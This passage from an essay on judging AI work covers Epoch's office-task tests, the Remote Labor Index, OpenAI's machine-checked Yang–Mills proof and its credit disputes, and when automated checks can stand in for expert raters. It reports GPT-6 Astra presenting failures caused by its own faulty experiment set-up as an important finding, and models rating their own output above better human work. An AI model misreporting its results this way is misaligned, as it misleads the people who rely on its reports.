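Epoch AI found a similar gap in office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

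The percentage makes the work look better than it is, because most deliverables are usable only if nearly everything in them is right. Suppose a report has to meet ten criteria, and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 1.3% of its reports would meet all ten. If the model met each criterion 95% of the time, about 60% would.

Some faults were also far more serious than a count of rubric items suggests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A program could confirm that the 22% was calculated correctly, but it takes someone who understands the experiment to notice that a mistake in the set-up caused the failures.

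Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, where Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Grading by hand therefore revealed a large difference between them that did not appear in the index.

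The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so they would have been poor substitutes for the human graders. The tasks and standards all come from one organisation, and another employer might rank the models differently. The average also leaves out some work that models can already do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt.

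The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered, and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released. The professional's work gives evaluators an example of what the AI's version may lack, which passes on expertise when nobody can write a complete list of criteria.

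### A machine-checked proof and the credit for it

In mathematics, a computer check can replace most of an expert's reading. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof, checked by computer in Lean, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November, a committee of five outside experts appointed by OpenAI accepted the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*).

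Lean had already checked the individual steps, so experts mainly had to judge whether the definitions and the final statement express the theorem that physicists care about. That still takes deep knowledge of the subject, but it involves far less text than the whole argument.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee of Douglas, Gross and colleagues also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Lean couldn't have detected this, because missing credit doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. Only a reader who knows the earlier work can notice the omission.

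OpenAI's choice of reviewers matters more for credit than for correctness. Anyone with the formal proof can rerun the checker without having to trust the reviewers. There is no such program for credit, so readers have to rely on the reviewers' knowledge and independence. The reviewers criticised OpenAI, which had appointed them, and that is some evidence of their independence.

A dispute over another OpenAI proof shows how few people may be able to notice such an omission. In September 2026, the company announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about the role of unpublished research by outside mathematicians. A literature search can't find unpublished work, so only those mathematicians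 and anyone they had told could tell if credit was missing, which would exclude most specialists.

### Which errors still need a rater

Automated checks can replace a rater when a rule can identify the error and is easy to write correctly. They can catch broken tables, arithmetic mistakes and invalid steps in a formal proof. A program can also catch citations to nonexistent articles by searching a database, which would be especially useful because even the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study seldom noticed invented citation details unprompted. It is harder to check whether a real article supports the claim.

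A check for wrong doses, faulty programs or missing medical advice relies on the expertise of the people who write it, rather than that of the people who rate the answers. This helps with errors that most raters miss. A dosing rule written by a pharmacist can catch a wrong dose even when nine lay raters would have outvoted the pharmacist on that answer. But nobody may notice a gap in the rule, because the answers it wrongly lets through are all marked as passing. Developers therefore still need experts to read some of the answers that pass, particularly after training a model on the check.

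Checks help least with taste, originality and the choice of a worthwhile research question. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences, and they use checks to support raters instead of replacing them. Their annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question, but the annotators made the final decision themselves. Other language models then used the human labels as examples to label far more data, which produced 26 million pairs for training reward models.

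On a test of whether reward models recognise correct answers, one of the new models scored 75.1, compared with 61.9 for a larger model the team had released earlier. On a test of human preferences, the scores were 70.6 and 63.6. The improvement was larger on the correctness test, as one would expect if looking things up gives raters knowledge they lack. But the new model also had a different starting point and much more training data, so the checks may not explain the difference.

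There is little direct evidence on whether models learn more from checks than from experts' preferences. The closest experiments, by Wang and by Yue and Vance, used AI judges and had no experts choose between answers. Rewarding correct answers improved one of Wang's models but made little difference to Yue and Vance's results on new questions.

A fair test of preferences against rubrics would train two copies of the same model on the same medical questions. One group of physicians would choose between pairs of answers to train the first copy, and another would write rubrics to train the second. Physicians from neither group would then grade both models on new questions, without seeing the rubrics. The two groups would work the same number of hours. At three minutes per comparison, an hour of a physician's time produces 20 preferences, while a rubric written in that hour can score any number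 of answers to the same question.
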